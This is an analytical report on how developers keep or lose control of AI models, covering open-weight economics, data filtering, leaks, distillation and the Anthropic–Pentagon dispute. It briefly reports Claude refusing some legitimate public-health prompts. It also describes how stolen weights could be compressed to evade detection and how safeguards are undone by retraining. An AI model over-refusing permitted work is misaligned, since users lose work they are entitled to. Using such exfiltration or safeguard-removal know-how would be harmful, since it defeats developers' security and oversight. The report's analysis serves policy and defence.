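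| Isolated network | Only if the customer shares records or admits inspectors | Only by training or filters that the customer leaves in place | Only if the customer installs the new version | Only with the customer's cooperation or a lock built in beforehand | Yes, if it can prove a breach |
| Open weights | No, except on its own servers | Only by training that users can undo | No, it can only publish a new version | No | Only against users it can find and sue |

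### Why developers publish weights anyway

A developer may give up these powers because it expects to earn more by doing so. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first period, a developer decides how open to be, and a customer builds a product on its AI model. In the second, a rival developer arrives.

Let η be the degree of openness. To reach quality *Q*, the customer has to spend *cQ*²/(1 + η) on adapting the model, where *c* is a constant. If it earns *m* for each unit of quality, its best choice is

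*Q* = *m*(1 + η)/2*c*.

Raising η from 0 to 1 therefore doubles the quality of the product. More people use it, and the developer collects more in fees.

The drawback is that the rival also learns from the open model, which cuts the customer's cost of adapting the rival's model in the second period by a factor of 1 + η. But the customer's experience with the first developer's model cuts the cost of staying by a factor of 1 + *kQ*, where *k* measures how much the customer learns from use. If the two developers charge the same and are equally open in the second period, the customer stays when *kQ* is greater than η.

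When *k* is small, the first developer will probably lose the customer anyway, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When *k* is very large, the developer can open the model and charge little, because the customer will have learned too much about the model to leave. When *k* is between these extremes, the developer does better to open the model less and slow the rival down.

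The analysis assumes that the developer earns a fee on every use, so it fits free downloads poorly. But a customer can also learn a lot about a free model. If the next version works in much the same way, the customer has a reason to choose it over a rival's, and the developer can attach new terms to it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over that version but may be in a stronger position when it offers the next one.

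### Limits built in before release

The developer of an open model can also try to make the model itself less dangerous before anyone downloads it. Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text that includes hazardous passages, then train it to refuse certain requests. People who have the weights can undo the refusal training with further training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether it is better to leave the hazardous text out of the training data from the start.

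The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to exclude knowledge that served as a harmless stand-in for expertise in biological weapons, and they measured it with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. Many of these questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer would have got 46 percent right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

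The filter's first stage searched each document for terms from a list and let through any that contained fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest by whether they were actually about the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged.

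The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than chance when they had to judge each biology answer separately. They remained substantially resistant when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had generally failed within several hundred steps. One of them failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not weaken the filter at all. Many honest companies retrain open models for their own purposes and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

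Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to do a hundred steps could easily do thousands more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The biology questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

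A filtered model can also use information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers included a summary of the relevant scientific paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard to the filtered models after training largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a very capable model, which may be able to explain or combine papers that the person could not follow.

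The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It does not show that filtering would work as well on a leading model that can work out a missing fact by reasoning. Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

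Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to filter it out in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion weights. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot offered the model on its own servers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot could still change its plans until it published them.

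According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in two of the later stages. It removed the material from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the material left in. In the test, a model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

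| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the unfiltered version had scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. One reason may be that Moonshot built the new model on top of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered the text before their models learned anything. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, which an attacker could train further.

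In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Baptista (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model can do. Moonshot does not claim to have made the model harmless, and it argues that open models help organisations check their own software. The company may also have had its government in mind, since a week earlier China had proposed banning the export of AI tools that generate malware.

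Under Moonshot's rule, the level of hacking ability it may publish rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable closed model. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. The developers of those models can watch for attackers and close their accounts, but Moonshot cannot do this with a downloaded copy. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores that suggest one developer can achieve little alone. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills moved its score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it, so an attacker could recover about half of the lost points by using DeepSeek's model instead.

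## How do weights and capabilities leave a developer's control?

Moonshot could decide when to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro and what to remove from it first. A developer has no such choice when someone leaks or steals its weights, or when a rival builds a model that is nearly as good. How much leverage the developer keeps depends on which of these happens, because a leak lets anyone get a copy, a theft usually gives one only to the thief, and a rival has only a similar model.

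### Publication and leaks

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can do little to restore the control the developer gave up. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. For instance, a government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't undo a completed download of the weights.

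A leak can take a model's weights out of the developer's control without its consent. Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used language model, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for a copy, and Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

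Meta defended its release strategy and went on approving researchers. It sent a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that fetched the leaked files. The licence probably also deterred law-abiding companies from building products on LLaMA. But Meta could not retrieve the copies or find most of the people who had them. It could still set the terms for the next version, Llama 2, which it released in July for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

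The American research organisation RAND (2024) counts LLaMA as one known case of an irreversible leak of a leading model, and mentions a second, more debatable case, in which a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The person who leaked LLaMA probably also had an approved copy. A developer that delivers a model to a customer's closed network therefore has to worry about the customer's staff as well as its own.

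People can gain unauthorised access to a model even if its weights haven't leaked. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began offering it to a limited group. Unlike Meta, a company in this position can cut the intruders off.

### Theft

A thief has good reason to keep stolen weights secret, so the developer's ordinary customers still have to go to the developer for access. But the developer loses its leverage over the thief, and may not know about the theft.

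RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state-sponsored hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, but RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach it.

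The obstacles are partly commercial. At level 5, a developer would have eight independent layers of security and would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies serving customers. A company that sells hosted access needs those copies online all day. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research. Some thought no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

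Two and a half years later, the leading developers still seem to be around level 3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report as placing them below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also rates the leading companies at roughly level 3. If these assessments are right, either company could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined state.

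An intruder who reaches a leading model's weights over a network still has to get terabytes of data out, and sending it quickly would attract attention. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an intruder could first compress the weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size, which would cut the time needed from months to days. This much compression damages the model, but the intruder can repair much of the damage later with further training.

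A faster transfer is more likely to succeed because each extra day gives the defenders another chance to notice it. If they have a probability *p* of noticing it each day and the transfer takes *T* days, the intruder succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a 100-day transfer succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a five-day transfer succeeds 95 percent of the time.

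Brown and colleagues tested their method only on small models, so their figures for leading models are extrapolations. After compression, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed somewhat less, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though it also received much less repair training. They also tried a defence that hides a mark in the weights to record where and when a copy originated. The mark survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It could help a developer prove in court that a rival was running its model, but it would not prevent the theft.

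### Imitation

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Many forbid competitors to distill their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used companies that resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of ordinary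 customers.

These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account. According to Anthropic, a single request could look harmless, and the campaigns became recognisable only when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that offers hosted access to its newest model therefore also gives imitators access to it.

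Anthropic made the attribution itself, using internet addresses, account data and in some cases information from other companies. It also uses the episode to argue for keeping restrictions on chip exports, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as important. It has not published a measurement of how much the rivals' models improved. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of improvement, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals. Meta doubted that 100,000 dialogues could have made ChatBIT very capable, and DeepSeek's total is not much larger. But DeepSeek was allegedly collecting Claude's step-by-step reasoning and its grading of other answers, which may be more useful than ordinary conversation.

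The developer loses less control through distillation than through a leak. It still has the only copy of its weights and can close accounts, check customers' identities and warn other companies. But it cannot remove what a rival's model has already learned, and it cannot control the rival's safeguards. If the rival publishes its own weights, some of the original model's abilities become available to everyone.

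Rivals can also learn the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak. A rival may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting this knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which few researchers would welcome.

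### How soon does a substitute arrive?

How long a customer has to wait for an open substitute for a closed model depends on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and looks for the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high. Epoch AI averages the gap over time, using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

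| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The best open models, on average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
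| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and secret tests suggests that some open models are less capable than they look. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble a public test, and the model may then disappoint customers with unusual work. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a developer used a model internally before selling it, its lead over imitators is longer than release dates suggest.

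A short lag can hide a large gap in ability. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the launch of the first closed model that did at least as well, even if the closed model did much better. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, counting from the launch of GPT-4o. But according to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o's launch.

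Customers also differ in which substitutes they can use. An American agency that is not allowed to run Chinese software has to compare closed models with Ergo instead of Kimi, and the wait for Ergo was about twice as long. Users of either open model also fall a day further behind every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later.

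METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long tasks would take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A 4.4-month lead over open models therefore lets closed models take on tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, says that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours. The developer of a closed model has much less leverage over a customer whose work consists of such tasks than over one with longer tasks.

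### Will the leaders' advantage last?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that spending more on computing power gives developers only a temporary advantage. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, and a leading developer that starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods, which together make each dollar go about 3.92 times as far each year.

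They judge models mainly by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If *C* is the amount of computation used in training, the loss is

*L* = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of computation can remove the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30 percent of the rest, so the same proportional increase brings a smaller improvement every time. After *t* years, the gap between the two developers is proportional to

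3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*),

where 14 is 3.92 times 3.57. The gap grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks. After ten years it is less than half of its peak, even though the leader is by then spending hundreds of thousands of times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a possible "governance window". While only a few organisations have the most capable models, regulators can aim their rules at those few, and trusted organisations can develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. The period also lets a small group accumulate power.

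The timing depends heavily on the formula. With an older estimate of how computation reduces loss, the peak comes at about ten years instead of 3.3. The paper's data are also mixed. The best models that cost customers between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were quickly catching up with the leaders, but the gap seemed to be constant or growing for models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget.

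The assumption that both developers have the same methods is doubtful. A leader that keeps its methods secret gets more from each dollar than its followers do, and the gap may then last much longer. Distillation tends to shorten the gap, because a follower can copy results without knowing how the leader achieved them.

The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Leading developers now train models on text from other models and by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing well. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for such training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. If so, deployment would strengthen a closed developer's position, because feedback from its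 customers would help it stay ahead of rivals.

Even a small difference in loss can matter when two models compete. A model that is slightly better at hacking may get in every time if it can keep looking for a flaw the defender missed. The formula averages over all kinds of text, so it is little help in predicting such contests.

Open models test the argument only indirectly, since a company like Moonshot spends vastly more than $1,000. They do show that a follower can nearly match a leader with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation for Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and distillation may account for part of the difference. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5.

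But open models have not clearly been catching up with the newest closed ones. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag at three months and seven points on its index, compared with four months and eight points since January 2026. Mozilla, however, estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, which suggests that the gap is narrowing. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Epoch AI's figures fit that description better than the idea of a single lead that ends permanently. Each new ability seems to be exclusive to closed models for some months, and by the time open models have it too, closed models usually have another.

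### Losing leverage without losing the weights

Suppose a hospital values a closed model at 100 a year and pays 20 for it, so it gains 80. An open model then appears that is worth 95 to the hospital and costs 6 to use. The hospital would gain 89 by switching, so the developer can no longer attach any conditions at its current price. It would have to cut the price by more than 9 for the hospital to prefer staying. The developer has lost this influence because the hospital has a better alternative, even though the closed model's weights are as secure as before.

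These figures are plausible. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30 percent of the price. But if moving its records system to the open model would cost the hospital 15, it would gain only 74 by leaving and would accept conditions that cost it less than 6. If the developer then releases a version worth 115 at the same price, that limit rises to 21. A customer that expects a good substitute within four months may wait rather than sign a long contract.

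A regulator also loses some of its influence once people can download a model with abilities similar to the one it wants to delay. The delay then protects the public less, and the company will use this to argue against it. For hacking, Barry's estimate suggests that people can download a similarly capable model six or seven months after a closed model's release. A regulator has more time if it begins testing when the developer first uses the model internally.

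## Could Anthropic keep its limits on military use once Claude was deployed?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on how the American military could use its Claude models. The limits stayed in the usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and the Pentagon barred the company from further work. Two federal courts have since ruled on whether the ban was lawful, with opposite results.

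### Two years without a dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the usage policy allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software can choose a target and fire without a human decision.

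The government worked with Anthropic despite these limits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not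 written to address. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services. After that, the department would have had to make an exception to a rule for all vendors to accept Anthropic's restrictions.

The wording matters most for uses that nobody has thought of yet. If the contract allows "all lawful uses", the customer can decide on those uses itself, limited only by the law. Grossman and Hart call this power residual rights of control. With a usage policy, somebody has to decide whether a new use is banned. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He later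 described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy itself. Michael and Lin may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic may have meant the call to make its limits more flexible, but an officer in the middle of an operation would still have had to wait for the company's answer.

### The ultimatum

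Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods that national defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Treating Claude as a danger is hard to reconcile with compelling its supply because it is essential.

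Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

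The Pentagon prepared its formal justification afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. He acted under two laws, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out. No American company had received the label before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

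Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the other law. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges gave less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One designation therefore remained in force while the other was on hold. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the one still in force, according to Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

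### What Anthropic could see and change

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it could not, and the Pentagon offered nothing to contradict it. A deployed Claude model does not change from day to day. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks, before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

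The commercial version of Claude has a system that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, that system only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contractual limit. After delivery, therefore, only Claude's training could affect what it did, and Claude Gov ran under conditions close to isolated deployment even though the platforms belonged to Anthropic's partners.

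Training can have a noticeable effect, however. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. But refusals are an imprecise way to enforce the two limits, because Claude may not be able to tell from a request for help with a database whether the database will be used for mass surveillance.

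Anthropic could still learn about military use by talking to people. During one overseas operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor supporting the operation, and Michael took it as questioning whether the use of Claude was proper. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael still cited the incident in his memo as evidence of a hostile attitude.

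When a developer cannot see how a customer uses its model, it relies almost entirely on contractors, employees and journalists to learn of violations. If it can lose its government business by asking a contractor a question, it will ask less often and be even less likely to detect them. Judge Lin's order records no breach of either of Anthropic's limits, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because Anthropic could not see the prompts.

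### Two rulings under two laws

In her final ruling on 27 August 2026, Judge Lin found almost entirely for Anthropic. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's decision under the other law.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
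| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
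| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a later chance to reply were enough |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful, but the Pentagon may choose another vendor | The exclusion stands |

The first law dates from 2011, and Lawfare, a legal publication, traces it to a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to break into classified military networks. Judge Lin held that the law covers hidden acts of that kind, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She also noted that the Pentagon kept changing its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver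 a "poisoned" new version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to adopt it, and that it had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. She considered Claude no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The president and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in their announcements, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. For instance, it never explained what milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

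The D.C. Circuit began with the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a written constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic's lack of access to the current version did not settle whether it could limit military use, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic shapes each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the decision as a victory for the president and the Pentagon.

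The argument about new versions is better than Michael's original one because it does not depend on a secret backdoor. Testing only partly answers it, because the Pentagon can check whether a new model refuses the tasks it has thought of, but a war may produce others. However, the argument applies to every developer, since they all shape every version of their models, and any model may refuse something unexpectedly. Anthropic differed in refusing a contract term. That may be a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is little evidence of whether the next Claude would fail in battle.

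Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, according to Law & Crime, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness". She read words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" as requiring a bad actor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that her two colleagues, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted at the same hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

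Much therefore depends on the word "manipulate". It covers ordinary safety training if it means any influence over how a product works, but only something closer to sabotage if it takes its meaning from the words around it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. The broad reading does not fit easily with a law that lists sabotage first, though the phrase "any person" shows that Congress meant to reach beyond foreign enemies.

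Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do have to plan around that uncertainty, whatever the supplier's motives, but the Pentagon could have removed it by ending the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Judge Lin and Lawfare both note that ordinary procurement law allows this. The Pentagon replied that ending its own contracts would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Judge Lin found that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary rules seemed to cover it.

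On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

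Even a complete win in court would not restore Anthropic's limits on military use. Judge Lin protected the company's right to criticise the government and to compete for contracts, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or accept any particular term.

### Who had leverage, and when?

Before the Pentagon had Claude, Anthropic could refuse to supply it, and this was enough to get a usage policy with the two limits. In the talks about GenAI.mil, Anthropic again had something to withhold, but the Pentagon also had a chance to reopen the terms. By then the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, or said it did. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, which suggests that it took those alternatives seriously.

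By 24 February the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic with much more than the loss of a customer. Their July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be about 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. The Pentagon could make a threat that no private customer could because it also had legal powers over its contractors, and because the president could give orders to every other agency.

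A threat gives leverage only if giving in removes it. The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin pointed out that, if so, accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation. If the argument was sincere, the ultimatum gave Anthropic no reason to agree. More likely, Hegseth would have dropped the threat if Anthropic had signed, and the lawyers came up with the argument later.

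Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon during the phase-out, even though the Pentagon depended on Claude. Anthropic did not host the deployed model and could not switch it off, so the Pentagon could keep using the version it had. The company could have withheld new versions or refused to help with the move, but Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Amodei had in any case repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This offer made leaving easier and so gave up some of Anthropic's bargaining power, though it may have reassured other customers that Anthropic would not try to stop them from leaving.

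The Pentagon's dependence on Claude weakened its legal argument more than its bargaining position. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court that the department was contradicting itself by requiring Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. If the Pentagon had feared sabotage, it would hardly have kept Claude on its systems until September. A slow removal makes more sense if it mainly wanted a different contract.

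The injunction of 26 March weakened the threat considerably. Before it, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Afterwards, the government argued in court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts and had risen in valuation.

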